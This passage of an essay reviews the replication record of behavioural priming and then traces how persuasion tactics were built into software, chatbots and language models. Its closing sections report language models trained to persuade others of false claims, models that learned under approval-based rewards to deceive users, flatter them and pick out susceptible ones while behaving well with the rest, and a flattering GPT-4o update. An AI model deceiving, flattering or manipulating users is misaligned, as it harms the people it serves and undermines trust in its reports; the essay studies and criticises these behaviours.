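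To test this, they invited 30 New York University students, one at a time, to take a supposed test of language ability. Each student received 30 sets of five words and made a four-word sentence from each. Half the students got sets containing words associated with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo", "wrinkle" and "grey", while the others got neutral words. None of the words referred to slowness. The experimenter then directed the student to the lift down the hall. A colleague pretending to wait for a professor used a hidden stopwatch to time the student's walk over the first 9.75 metres.

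Students who had worked with the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30, which correspond to walking speeds of about 4.2 and 4.8 kilometres an hour. When Bargh and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 30 students, the averages were 8.20 and 7.23 seconds. The standardized effects were large (*d* = 1.04 and 0.79), but each group had only 15 people, and the 95% confidence interval around 1.04 runs from about 0.3 to 1.8.

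No student said that the words had affected how they walked. Bargh and colleagues also gave the sentence task to 19 other students and questioned them closely afterwards. One noticed a link with old age but could not say how it might have changed their behaviour.

The same article reports two other effects. Students who had unscrambled words about rudeness interrupted a conversation sooner than students who had unscrambled neutral or polite words. In the other experiment, the researchers flashed photographs of Black or white men's faces for a few hundredths of a second, then pretended that the computer had lost the student's work. Students shown Black faces reacted with more hostility. Only the faces were subliminal, and students in the walking experiments could read every word.

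Bargh and colleagues argued that a prime should work only if the behaviour already suits the person's situation and aims. They wrote that flashing pictures of Pepsi or popcorn during a film "did not and does not work", because getting up to buy them conflicts with the reason for being in the cinema. The word "Florida" did not lead any students to buy an apartment there, but a cue could plausibly affect how fast they left the laboratory, since they had to walk at some speed.

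### Reminders of money and flashes of a brand name

Other researchers soon tried many more cues. In 2006 Kathleen Vohs, Nicole Mead and Miranda Goode published nine experiments on reminders of money. In one, students received $2 in coins and unscrambled some phrases, and later could donate to a student fund. Students whose phrases mentioned money gave 77 cents on average, while the others gave $1.34. Vohs and her colleagues proposed that thinking about money makes people feel self-sufficient, so they become less inclined to help others or to ask for help. Marketing researchers had by then also used web page backgrounds as primes.

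In the same year, Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus tested subliminal advertising. It had been notorious since 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary announced that hidden messages in a cinema had increased sales of Coca-Cola and popcorn. Vicary later admitted that he had too little data to show anything. Karremans and colleagues flashed the name of a soft drink, Lipton Ice, during an unrelated computer task, then asked participants to choose between that drink and a mineral water. The flashes made people more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they were thirsty. The two experiments together had fewer than 200 participants, and dividing them into thirsty and not thirsty made the groups even smaller.

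Even if the result is right, the influence was limited. The flashes affected which of two drinks thirsty people picked when the choice was immediate and mattered little, but they did not make anyone thirsty.

### What the experimenters expected

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the walking experiment in Brussels with 120 students, twice as many as in the two original experiments together. They timed the students with infrared beams hidden in the corridor instead of a stopwatch. Students who had unscrambled old-age words took 6.27 seconds to walk the corridor and the others took 6.39, a difference well within the range of chance and opposite in direction to the original finding.

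Doyen and colleagues then tested whether the experimenters' expectations could produce the effect. They recruited 10 people to run the experiment on 50 new participants. They spent an hour persuading half of these experimenters that old-age words make people walk more slowly, and the other half that the words make people walk faster. To reinforce the belief, they made each experimenter's first participant an accomplice who behaved as predicted. The experimenters knew which participants had received the old-age words, and they timed everyone with a stopwatch because Doyen and colleagues had told them the infrared equipment was unreliable.

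| What experimenters expected | How the walk was timed | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Infrared beams | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Infrared beams | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

The infrared times show that participants walked more slowly after the old-age words only when the experimenter expected them to, perhaps because these experimenters spoke or moved more slowly themselves. When experimenters expected faster walking, the words made no real difference to walking speed. The stopwatch still showed an effect of more than half a second, which came entirely from timing errors.

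Participants given the old-age words did not speed up when experimenters expected faster walking, so Doyen and colleagues suggested that the words and the experimenter's behaviour had worked together, not that priming was an illusion. But their second experiment, with 25 participants under each expectation, was little bigger than the ones it called into question. It shows how experimenters could create such an effect by accident, but not that this happened in New York. Doyen and colleagues also complained that the 1996 article described no precautions to keep the experimenter from knowing which words a student had received, but Bargh and colleagues had written that the experimenter packed the tests beforehand and picked packets at random.

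Bargh replied in an angry blog post, which he later deleted. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reviews the post's objections in *Elderly Priming* (Replication Index, 2026), a history of the dispute. One was that Doyen and colleagues had put an old-age word in every sentence, which might have made the theme too obvious. When they showed participants four pictures and asked which kind of person the sentences might have been about, those who had worked with the old-age words did pick the elderly person more often than chance. Another objection was that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness. Doyen and colleagues had chosen some of their words by asking 80 people to describe old age, whereas Bargh and colleagues had never checked whether their students made the association. Doyen and colleagues ran a further study designed to meet the objections, and it also failed to replicate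 the effect.

### Failures that looked like discoveries

Weak results for the walking effect date back to 1998, according to Replication Index, although psychologists often treat 2012 as the year the effect collapsed. In the 1998 study, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues compared the walking speeds of participants primed with old-age words and neutral words, and found differences of *d* = 0.25 and 0.29, neither of them significant. Their article focused mainly on participants who also answered a question about the elderly Dutch Queen Mother. These participants walked faster than everyone else, which the researchers presented as a discovery about when priming reverses.

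Later researchers reported that the effect depended on how self-conscious people were, or on their attitudes to the elderly. A team could publish such a finding as a success if the effect differed between two kinds of people or two conditions, even if there was no overall difference between old-age and neutral words. Bargh then cited several of these studies as support. A few other studies did find large effects.

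Schimmack pooled the 15 tests published by 2012 and, after correcting for publication bias, estimated an average effect of *d* = 0.42, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. A very large new study could therefore have found anything from a slight reversal to an effect as big as the original. If the true effect were 0.42, an experiment with 30 people would have about a 20% chance of reaching significance, and two such experiments would both succeed about 4% of the time. Bargh and colleagues may have been lucky, or something particular to their procedure may have inflated the effect.

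### Kahneman's letter

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who shared the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics, devoted a chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) to priming and told readers that "disbelief is not an option". In September 2012 he emailed priming researchers to warn that their field had become "the poster child for doubts about the integrity of psychological research". He cited the failed replications, recent cases of fraud, and the suspicion that researchers were leaving negative results unpublished. Yong reported in *Psychology Receives Challenge to Clean Up Its Act* that Kahneman wanted laboratories to form a ring in which each would repeat another's work.

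The proposal was practical because a single experiment with 400 people would have had about a 98% chance of detecting a true effect of *d* = 0.40, and several laboratories could easily have shared the work. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes the response as mostly silence, and the ring never formed. When asked why he did not run the walking experiment again, Bargh said that nobody would believe the result, and that he did not want students who would soon need jobs to spend their time on stigmatized research.

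Kahneman changed his position in February 2017, after Schimmack, Heene and Kesavan (2017) argued in *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck* that the studies behind his chapter were too small to have succeeded so consistently. If ten studies each have an even chance of detecting a real effect, all ten will succeed only about once in a thousand attempts, so an unbroken run of successes suggests that some failures are missing. Kahneman replied in the comments that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies", meaning studies with too few people to detect the effect reliably. He now thought the effects must be smaller and less robust than he had claimed.

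In the comment, which Epstein quotes in *The "Lesson I Have Learned" Mindset*, Kahneman also explained why he had believed them. He still held that people should accept an implausible conclusion when a large body of published evidence supports it, but only "when all relevant results are published".

### The larger retests

Researchers outside the field ran the large replications that Kahneman had asked for. One of the first failed replications tested money priming. In 2013 Eugene Caruso and colleagues had reported that people who read instructions over a faint picture of banknotes became more supportive of the existing social system. A project called Many Labs repeated the experiment in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people and reported in 2014 that the banknotes made no detectable difference. In 2019 Doug Rohrer, Hal Pashler and Christine Harris repeated one of the experiments by Vohs and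 colleagues and also found no effect of money. In the same year Paul Lodder and colleagues pooled 246 effects of money primes and found an average of *d* = 0.31, but an average of 0.01 among preregistered studies.

Another well-known experiment found that people who thought about professors answered 13% more trivia questions correctly than people who thought about football hooligans. Twenty-three laboratories retested this in 2018 with 4,493 people, using a procedure based on advice from the original researchers. The two groups' scores differed by 0.14 percentage points.

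Mac Giolla and colleagues collected 70 close replications of priming experiments, which tried to follow the original methods as exactly as possible. The replications covered 49 findings about judgements, attitudes or behaviour. The original studies had 63 participants on average, and the replications had 434.

| Who ran the replication | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average effect (*d*) |
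|---|---|---|---|
| A team including an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| An independent team | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

If none of these primes had any effect, the independent teams would still be expected to get one or two significant results in the right direction by chance, and would get none about a quarter of the time. If every prime had an effect of 0.40, it would be practically impossible for all 52 to fail.

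One explanation for the gap is that the original researchers have a skill that others lack. Mac Giolla and colleagues find this hard to believe, since more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications. Another explanation is that teams with a reputation at stake were more likely to publish their successes, or had more freedom in analysing their data. This fits better with the fact that 11 of the 12 successful replications were not preregistered. However, the 49 findings are not a random sample. Researchers may have preferred to retest results that already looked doubtful, so the record does not prove that every behavioural prime is useless.

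### The case for the defence

Defenders of priming argue that individual failed retests matter less than the evidence as a whole. Weingarten and colleagues pooled 352 published and unpublished effects of word primes on behaviour and found an average of about *d* = 0.35. Dai and colleagues also included pictures and broader ideas such as God and money. They found an average of 0.37 across 351 studies, which they called solid evidence that priming "is a real psychological phenomenon".

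They also found clear signs of publication bias and tried several ways of correcting for it:

| Estimate | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.37 |
| Projection to a very large study, by the method they preferred (PEESE) | 0.29 |
| Severe bias in favour of significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| Projection to a very large study, by a stricter method (PET) | 0.15 |
| Severe bias in favour of significant results in the predicted direction only | 0.03 |
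| Preregistered studies only (13 effects) | 0.02 |

Smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, and the two projections extend that trend to estimate what an enormous study would find. The two rows on severe bias use different assumptions about which results researchers publish. Dai and colleagues thought it more realistic that significant results are published whichever way they point, since their data included negative effects. The 1998 experiment with the Queen Mother gives this view some support, because its headline result was a reversal. But if researchers mostly publish results that match their predictions, the average falls almost to zero. In a separate analysis that allowed for several effects coming from the same study, the average stayed above zero even under extreme bias, at about 0.14.

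Dai and colleagues gave little weight to the preregistered studies because there were so few. They added that poor methods can make a replication fail, and that journals may now prefer failures to successes. Both are possible, but the 52 independent replications are much harder to dismiss than 13 effects.

Another argument is that primes work through goals. As with Lipton Ice, a cue may influence only people who already want something related to it. Weingarten and colleagues found stronger effects when the primed behaviour or goal mattered to participants. In the later meta-analysis, primes that named a behaviour or a goal had an average effect of 0.38 when researchers did not change the goal's value, and −0.45 when they made the goal less attractive. Making the goal more attractive hardly changed the effect, which does not fit the theory well. Few of the studies varied a goal's value, so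 these estimates are uncertain. Goals also do not easily explain the reported effect of the old-age words, since walking slowly to a lift serves no obvious goal for a student.

A third defence is that most behavioural priming studies test each person only once, without the repeated measurements that help make semantic priming so reliable. Zwaan (2018), reviewing a draft by Andrew Rivers and Jeffrey Sherman, agreed that researchers had paid too little attention to this difference. Replying to commentaries on a later article, Sherman and Rivers wrote that all the commenters had accepted that the difference was important for reproducibility, but that critics of social priming were "largely unmoved".

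The best evidence for this argument comes from Keith Payne, Jazmin Brown-Iannuzzi and Chris Loersch, who published six experiments with 988 people in 2016. Participants in a gambling game chose whether to bet or pass in each round. Just before each choice, they saw a word that suggested one of the options. The words consistently influenced choices when the odds were unclear, even when the words were subliminal or the researchers had warned participants to ignore them.

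These experiments show that a prime can affect a choice, but the cue named one of the options and came immediately before the decision, as "nurse" does before "doctor". The experiments therefore offer little support for the idea that a photograph in a canteen changes what someone chooses a few minutes later. Repeated measurement also makes small effects easier to detect, but that can't explain why the average effect in the independent replications was almost exactly zero, because those studies together had enough participants to reveal even a small average effect.

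### How a positive average can coexist with failed replications

Publication bias alone can produce an average like the one Dai and colleagues found. Suppose that 1,000 teams test a cue that does nothing, each with 15 people in the treatment group and 15 in the control group. With groups this small, a difference must reach a *d* of about 0.75 to be statistically significant. About 25 teams will reach that level in the predicted direction by chance, with an average effect of about 0.9. If those 25 publish, along with 35 teams that found little or no effect, the 60 published studies will average about 0.37. A large replication will then find no effect.

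The average effect can also be positive when only some primes work. A meta-analysis of 100 medicines might find that patients improved on average even if 70 of the medicines were useless, and a doctor would still need to know which ones to prescribe. Dai and colleagues estimate that the true effects of primes vary so much that the effect in a new study could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 1.2. They also estimate that nearly one prime in five would have the opposite of its intended effect.

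Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), Schimmack's critique of the meta-analysis, makes this the central objection. He argues that researchers can't study how priming works until they can name a procedure that reliably produces it. He also points out that 84% of the effects came from visible primes, and only about 38% from studies that questioned participants closely about what they had noticed. Some participants may have responded to a visible cue deliberately, for instance because they guessed what the experimenter wanted. The average effect therefore provides little evidence about whether cues can direct behaviour without people's knowledge, the claim that made priming famous.

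Both sides could be partly right, since some primes probably influence some behaviour and the average published effect is probably too high. Someone deciding whether to put up the athlete's picture in the canteen would get more useful evidence from a large, preregistered test of that picture or a very similar one.

### Subliminal advertising and AI negotiators

Trappey (1996) combined earlier studies of subliminal advertising and estimated its effect on consumer choice at *r* = 0.059. At that effect size, if 50% of shoppers would choose a brand without the hidden message, about 56% would choose it with the message. If only 20% would otherwise choose it, about 25% would choose it with the message. The message accounts for about a third of 1% of the variation in people's choices. A study would need more than 2,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

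The estimated gain of five or six percentage points comes from small, older studies and may be inflated by publication bias. Participants also made many of their choices in a laboratory, without the prices, habits and rival advertisements that influence real purchases. A gain of that size would still be valuable to a company with millions of customers, if it were real.

People still fear hidden messages, although the evidence that they work has not held up. In 2026 Smolinski and colleagues published ethical guidelines for AI agents that negotiate on someone's behalf, and warned that such agents could exploit unconscious priming far more precisely than people can. They cited the 1996 article by Bargh and colleagues. In August, Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* criticised them for not mentioning that the walking effect had since failed to replicate.

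Schimmack accepted that AI negotiators raise a real ethical concern, but argued that the danger lies in methods people can see rather than in cues flashed on a screen. An agent could learn which arguments appeal to a particular buyer, flatter that buyer, create a sense of urgency or leave out inconvenient facts. The criticism of the evidence is sound, but experiments on priming can't show whether AI systems are better than people at visible persuasion.

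Visible influence can also go unnoticed. A user can read every word of a writing assistant's suggestions without realising that they are slanted. The European Union's ban on certain subliminal techniques in AI therefore covers only some of the ways an AI system could influence people without their noticing.

### What is established, disputed and discredited

People recognize a word faster when it follows a related one. This effect is well established, and there is good evidence that it can happen when the first word is subliminal. Cues that appear just before an uncertain choice and point to one of the options can also influence that choice, but far fewer experiments support this.

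Researchers still disagree about whether cues linked to a goal affect people who already have that goal, such as whether a flashed brand name influences thirsty people. They also disagree about how much of the average effect in the meta-analyses would remain if every study had been published. Trait words may influence how people judge a stranger, but the largest retest found almost no effect.

Several famous claims have failed in larger retests. Thinking about professors did not improve trivia scores, and a picture of banknotes did not change people's view of society. Words about old age slowed people's walking in a few small studies, but not in a larger experiment in Brussels that timed them automatically. Nobody has shown that hidden messages can make people act against their own aims, and there is no good evidence that incidental cues reliably cause large changes in behaviour.

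## How the techniques were built into software, 1997 to 2026

Software designers adopted ideas from the psychology of influence in the 1990s, long before the large retests of priming and dissonance. At first they built a tactic into a product as a fixed feature that every user encountered. Later systems recorded how each user responded and chose tactics accordingly. Chatbots then made persuasive requests in conversation, and an operator can now tell a language model to use a strategy by writing a line of instructions.

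### Computers as persuaders

The Stanford researcher BJ Fogg introduced the word "captology" for the study of computers as persuasive technologies. *Captology* (Fogg, 1997) proposed a conference session on the subject and described two hypothetical products: a CD-ROM to entice children to eat more fruit and vegetables, and a pocket organiser to help students spend their money wisely. The session's agenda included the ethics of such products.

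*How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), presented at the same conference, reported an experiment on whether people return favours to a machine. The 76 participants first searched for information on a computer that gave them either very useful or mediocre results. They could then help a computer by comparing colours on its screen for as long as they liked. Half stayed at the same computer, and half moved to an identical one.

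Among people who had received useful results, those who stayed at the same computer made 11.0 comparisons on average and worked for 104 seconds, while those who moved to another made 5.9 and worked for 60 seconds. Among people who had received poor help, those who stayed made more mistakes than those who moved.

This study tested reciprocity, not priming or commitment, and each group had only 19 people. It still matters for commitment techniques because Burger and Petty found that the low-ball depends on an obligation to a particular requester. If people can feel that they owe something to one computer but not to an identical one, they might also feel bound by what they have told a computer.

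*Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) defined persuasion as an attempt to change or reinforce what people think, feel or do. Persuasion therefore requires intent, so a rainstorm that leads people to buy umbrellas does not persuade them. Machines have no intentions either, so on this definition a computer is persuasive only if the people who make, distribute or adopt it want to change someone's attitudes or behaviour. A company may design a video game to teach children healthy habits, or a mother may give her son an organiser hoping he will become tidier. Someone who buys a calorie counter to change their own diet uses it much like a commitment device.

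Fogg also distinguished three roles a computer can play. A heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm is a tool, and a museum exhibit that simulates the risks of unsafe sex is a medium. A cartoon character that praises children for eating vegetables is a social actor, because children respond to it partly as they would to a person. Chatbots later relied mainly on the social role.

### Backgrounds, trials and streaks

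The simplest way to build a prime into software is to put it on the page. *When Web Pages Influence Choice* (Mandel and Johnson, 2002) reports online experiments that varied the pictures and colours behind product descriptions. In the best-known case, shoppers comparing sofas saw either clouds, which suggest comfort, or coins, which suggest price. The backgrounds changed what both experts and novices chose. Novices also looked up different information, which explained the change in their choices, but experts' searches did not change in this way.

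The result for novices is more plausible than the claim that words about old age slow people's walking. A shopper who notices coins and then compares prices has found a real reason to buy the cheaper sofa, even though the coins weren't one. But the experiments date from before preregistration, and the banknote picture that failed in 36 samples was also a screen background. That study measured support for the social system, which is less closely related to money than the price of a sofa is, so its failure doesn't settle whether the coins influenced novices.

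Other fixed designs rely on small commitments. A free trial asks people only to sign up, and they decide about paying later. People who keep paying may have started to see themselves as subscribers, but they may also have grown to like the product or forgotten to cancel. Klaus Miller, Navdeep Sahni and Avner Strulov-Shlain studied the role of forgetting in a field experiment with a European newspaper. Fewer readers took a cheap trial when it would renew automatically than when it would end on its own, which suggests that many expected to forget. Regulators have since taken companies to court over subscriptions that are easy to start but hard to cancel.

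Stepwise sign-up splits one large request into several small ones. A site may ask for an email address on the first page, a few preferences on the second and a bank card on the last. Nicolas Guéguen and Céline Jacob tested a similar sequence in 2001 on a website about children injured by landmines. Visitors who were first asked to sign a petition were more likely to go on to the donation page, even though no person was present to make either request.

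A sequence can also work because people dislike leaving a task unfinished. In 2006 Joseph Nunes and Xavier Drèze gave 300 car wash customers one of two loyalty cards. Both required eight more stamps for a free wash, but one was blank and the other had ten spaces with two already stamped. Of the customers with blank cards, 19% earned the free wash, compared with 34% of those with stamped cards. The 15-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 25 points. These customers had made no earlier choice to stay consistent with, so a progress bar on a sign-up form may get people to finish for reasons unrelated to commitment.

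Streaks count how many days in a row someone has used an app. Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch (2023) found that people were more likely to continue an activity when a record highlighted an unbroken streak than a broken one. A streak can serve as a commitment device for a person who wants to learn Spanish, but it can also bring back someone who has stopped learning anything and only wants to keep the number going.

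### Why small effects matter to a large operator

Most psychology experiments are too small to detect an effect of one or two percentage points. A company with millions of users can detect it easily and has more to gain from it.

Suppose that a direct request succeeds with 10% of users and a stepwise one with 12%. How clearly a test will reveal the gap depends on its standard error, which measures how much the observed gap would typically vary from one test to another:

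standard error = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 0.10 and 0.12, and *n* is the number of people in each group.

| People in each group | Agree to direct request | Agree to stepwise request | Standard error of the gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 6 | about 6 points | −10 to 14 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | about 0.44 points | 1.1 to 2.9 points |

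With 50 people per group, the gap is one person, and the result is compatible with a large benefit or a large loss. With 10,000 per group, the gap is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the company then uses the stepwise request with 10 million users, it gains about 200,000 agreements.

Facebook's reminder to vote in the 2010 US elections also had a small effect on a very large number of people. About 60 million users saw a version with pictures of friends who had clicked a button marked "I Voted". Bond and colleagues (2012) compared them with users who saw no reminder, matching a sample of accounts to public voting records. They estimated that the reminder raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, or about 60,000 votes, before counting any effect on the users' friends. The message relied mainly on the example of other people rather than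 on priming or commitment, but a laboratory experiment could not have detected an effect that small from any technique.

A company that tests many designs can still mistake one that won by luck for a better design. A large operator can guard against this by testing the winner again on new users, which may take only a few days.

### Learning which tactic works on whom

An ordinary test finds the design that works best on average. Around 2010 the Dutch researcher Maurits Kaptein and his American colleague Dean Eckles proposed what they called persuasion profiles, which are sets of estimates of how strongly each influence strategy affects one particular person.

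Online shops already recommended more crime novels to people who bought them. With a persuasion profile, a shop could also adapt its pitch to the customer, describing the same novel as a bestseller, a critic's choice or nearly sold out. It could appeal to commitment by reminding a customer that they had said they wanted to read more. Kaptein and Eckles worried that a profile built to sell books might also help someone else sell loans.

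In one of Kaptein's experiments, published in 2012, 73 people received text messages encouraging them to snack less for two weeks. They had first completed a questionnaire about their susceptibility to different kinds of influence, including commitment. People whose messages matched their answers reduced their snacking more than people who received random or deliberately mismatched messages. In another study, Kaptein and Eckles found that people responded very differently to the same strategy, and that a strategy could work on average but put some people off.

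A system can build a profile of a user without a questionnaire by trying different tactics, recording the results and updating its estimates of how well each one works. It mostly uses the tactic with the best estimate, but occasionally tries another in case the estimate is wrong. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler with several machines to choose from has to find out which pays best while also trying to win.

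A single user provides very little data. If someone responds to a given tactic 20% of the time and receives it ten times, the standard error of the measured rate is about 13 points. A system therefore has to combine each person's record with data from everyone else. Suppose a tactic succeeds 10% of the time overall, and the system gives this average the weight of 20 observations. If a user has responded to 3 of 5 such messages, the combined estimate is (2 + 3) ÷ (20 + 5), or 20%, well below the 60% in the user's own record.

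Commitment tactics are particularly hard to profile in this way because a user who agrees to one request has a new commitment that may affect their response to every later one. Seeing the word "bestseller", by comparison, leaves a user much the same the next day. A system that treats each request as a separate trial could mistake an effect of an earlier request for an effect of a later one.

The evidence from this period supports the idea that people differ in their responses, but a study in which 73 people sent and received messages about snacks can't show how well profiles would work in commerce. Companies with enough data to measure this had little reason to publish their results.

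### PersuasionForGood

Earlier software mostly chose among messages that people had written in advance. To build a system that could hold a persuasive conversation, researchers needed examples. In 2019, Xuewei Wang, Weiyan Shi and colleagues published PersuasionForGood, a dataset they had collected of 1,017 conversations in which one online worker tried to persuade another to donate part of their pay to the charity Save the Children.

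The researchers labelled the sentences in 300 of the conversations by persuasion strategy. Of the ten strategies, seven were appeals, such as giving evidence, telling a personal story or describing the charity's record, and the other three were kinds of question. One of the appeals was the foot-in-the-door, in which the persuader suggested a very small donation and asked for more once the other person seemed willing.

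With the labels, researchers could train software to recognise a strategy in a sentence, and then train a dialogue system to produce one. Mishra and colleagues (2022) gave their system a numerical reward for each reply, based on how persuasive, emotionally suitable, polite and coherent it was, and whether it avoided repetition. The system could then learn from these rewards as well as by imitating people.

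But the conversations are poor evidence of which strategies work, because the persuaders chose their strategies as they went along. A persuader might have asked for a larger sum because the other person already sounded generous. Giving practical information about how to donate was the strategy most clearly associated with donations, but people who have decided to give are also the most likely to ask how. A system that imitates these conversations could therefore reproduce tactics that had no effect, along with any that helped.

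### A chatbot asks for a favour

Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020), in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, tested the foot-in-the-door technique in a randomized experiment. Their chatbot answered customers' questions for a fictional online bank, using IBM software to interpret what people typed and replying from a script. German participants had to find out whether they could use their debit card in the United States.

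After answering, the chatbot asked everyone to fill in a questionnaire that would take five to seven minutes. Half of the participants were first asked for something smaller, a rating of the conversation from one to five stars. The experiment also varied how human the chatbot seemed. The human-like version called itself Alex, said "I", asked how people were and reacted to their answers.

| Version of the chatbot | Agreed to the questionnaire |
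|---|---|
| Plain, questionnaire only | 63% |
| Plain, star rating first | 77% |
| Human-like, questionnaire only | 84% |
| Human-like, star rating first | 95% |

Both the star rating and the human-like style had statistically significant effects. With the plain chatbot, the share of people who agreed rose from 63% to 77% when the smaller request came first, an increase of about a fifth. Adam and colleagues describe people who got the smaller request first as "more than twice as likely" to agree, but that figure compares odds, the number of people who agree for each one who refuses.

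The analysis included 153 people, or about 38 per group. The researchers had removed 22 participants who declined to give a star rating. This made the technique look better than it was, because the stepwise results counted only people who had agreed to the first request, and the error could be large enough to reverse the result. If the two halves of the experiment were equal in size before the removals, the chatbot asked about 88 people for a rating, of whom 66 gave one and about 57 then agreed to the questionnaire. If all 22 refusers had also turned down the questionnaire, the stepwise approach would have succeeded with 57 of 88 people, or 65%, compared with about 74% for the direct request. The technique raised compliance overall only if more than about 8 of the 22 would have agreed to the questionnaire.

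The researchers also removed 97 people who failed questions about what the chatbot had done, such as whether it had asked for feedback twice. People who pay close attention to a chatbot's requests may respond to them differently from people who barely read them.

Chartrand and colleagues had found that the technique backfires when the same person makes the second request immediately after the first, as the chatbot did. The favourable result might mean that people are more patient with software, or that a second request for feedback felt like a continuation of the first. It might also come from leaving out people who refused. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

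Adam and colleagues expected the foot-in-the-door technique to work better when people felt more human presence in the conversation, because they would then care more about appearing consistent. They found no sign of this. The star rating added 14 points with the plain chatbot and 11 with the human-like one, although with groups of this size the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The result suggests that people may want to see themselves as consistent even when nobody seems to be watching.

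The study measured only whether participants agreed. The conversation ended as soon as they clicked "Yes" or "No", so nobody had to spend the five to seven minutes. Studies of language models have since measured whether people do what they agree to.

### Naming a strategy, or training a model to choose one

A language model can produce new wording for every user and answer objections that nobody foresaw, whereas a scripted chatbot can make only the requests its designers wrote. An operator can specify a strategy in the system prompt, as the researchers did with eight strategies in the petition experiment, and change it later without rebuilding anything.

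A developer can train a model to pick a persuasion strategy instead of telling it which one to use. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*. They had one language model try to convince another of something false, for example that a writer who had worked in Munich had worked in Paris. The 11 strategies they could tell the persuader to use included appealing to authority, repeating the claim and making the message easy to read, but no commitment techniques.

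For the training, they collected pairs of messages about the same false claim, one that had convinced the listener and one that had failed. They then used a method called direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model to make the successful message more probable relative to the failed one. In simplified form, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × log(*p*₊ ÷ *p*₋))

Here *p*₊ is the probability that the model would write the successful message and *p*₋ the probability that it would write the failed one. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the difference counts. The loss is about 0.69 when both messages are equally probable, and it falls towards zero as the successful one becomes more probable relative to the failed one. This training requires no explanation of why a message worked.

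| Persuading model | Success with no strategy named | Success with the best strategy named | Success with no strategy named, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 29.0% | 41.6% (scarcity) | 30.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44.4% | 55.3% (repetition) | 40.8% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 68.1% | 76.1% (easy reading) | 69.6% |

Naming the most effective strategy in the instructions raised success by 8 to 13 points, but that strategy differed between models. Naming scarcity raised LLaMA's success by almost 13 points and Qwen's by less than 2, while naming flattery lowered the success of all three models. When the instructions named no strategy, training changed success by 1.3, −3.6 and 1.6 points. This is the condition that matters if the model is supposed to choose for itself. With 1,919 test claims, the two gains are small enough to be due to chance.

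Ju and colleagues present the training more favourably, because it improved success under many of the named strategies and led the models to use a wider range of them. Falcon used flattery in 29% of its messages before training and 18% afterwards. But a wider range is useful only if it convinces more listeners. The listeners were also copies of the persuading models, and how well a technique gets a language model to repeat a falsehood may not predict how well it works on people.

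In a 2025 study of political conversations with almost 77,000 people and 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions by up to 27%. One of their training methods used a second model to predict which of several draft replies would be most persuasive, then sent that reply. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

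In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of training makes a language model more persuasive. They assigned 835 Americans to read either neutral texts or arguments by one of several models on ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state. Training a small model on examples of persuasive writing made its arguments change opinions more (*d* = 0.30). A random reader of the trained model's arguments would shift further than a random reader of the original model's about 58% of the time.

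A further round of training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added almost nothing (*d* = 0.03). The pairs came from the same collection of texts as the earlier examples, so there may have been little left to learn from them. With about 175 people in each group, the result is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest loss. GPT-4, an older model, did no better than the neutral texts, even though it had instructions to persuade and information about each reader.

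Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their study, and they measured opinions immediately after each text, not actions. Participants read fixed texts and could not reply. A model that learned to choose its next move based on a user's last answer would be closer to using a commitment technique. The experiments with people are evidence that training can make a model more persuasive, but they don't yet show that it teaches a model when to use a small commitment.

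### Tactics that nobody asked for

A developer can also build a persuasive system unintentionally. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different outputs, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. If the score is based on a user's approval or the length of a visit, the system will tend to learn whatever raises it, which may include flattery even if no instruction mentions it.

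*Artificial Influence* (2023), an essay on persuasion by AI, gives Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot originally created by Microsoft, as an early example of a system built around engagement. Its developers designed it to maximise the number of turns in each conversation, and it averaged 23, compared with 9 in text conversations between people. The essay also discusses recommendation systems, which choose the next video or post for a user and often aim to increase clicks or viewing time. Critics have accused YouTube and Facebook of steering users towards extreme material because it held their attention.

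Long conversations don't prove that Xiaoice persuaded anyone. According to the essay, researchers also do not know whether real recommendation systems change users' preferences to make them easier to predict. Simulations show only that they could. The essay argues that designers should not assume a system is harmless just because they never meant it to persuade. Fogg's definition requires human intent, so it would exclude many of these cases.

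Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in a 2025 conference paper by training language models to earn approval from simulated users, which were played by other models. The settings included therapy-style chats and help with bookings. The models learned to deceive users and encourage harmful habits when doing so earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behave properly with everyone else.

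OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of release because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

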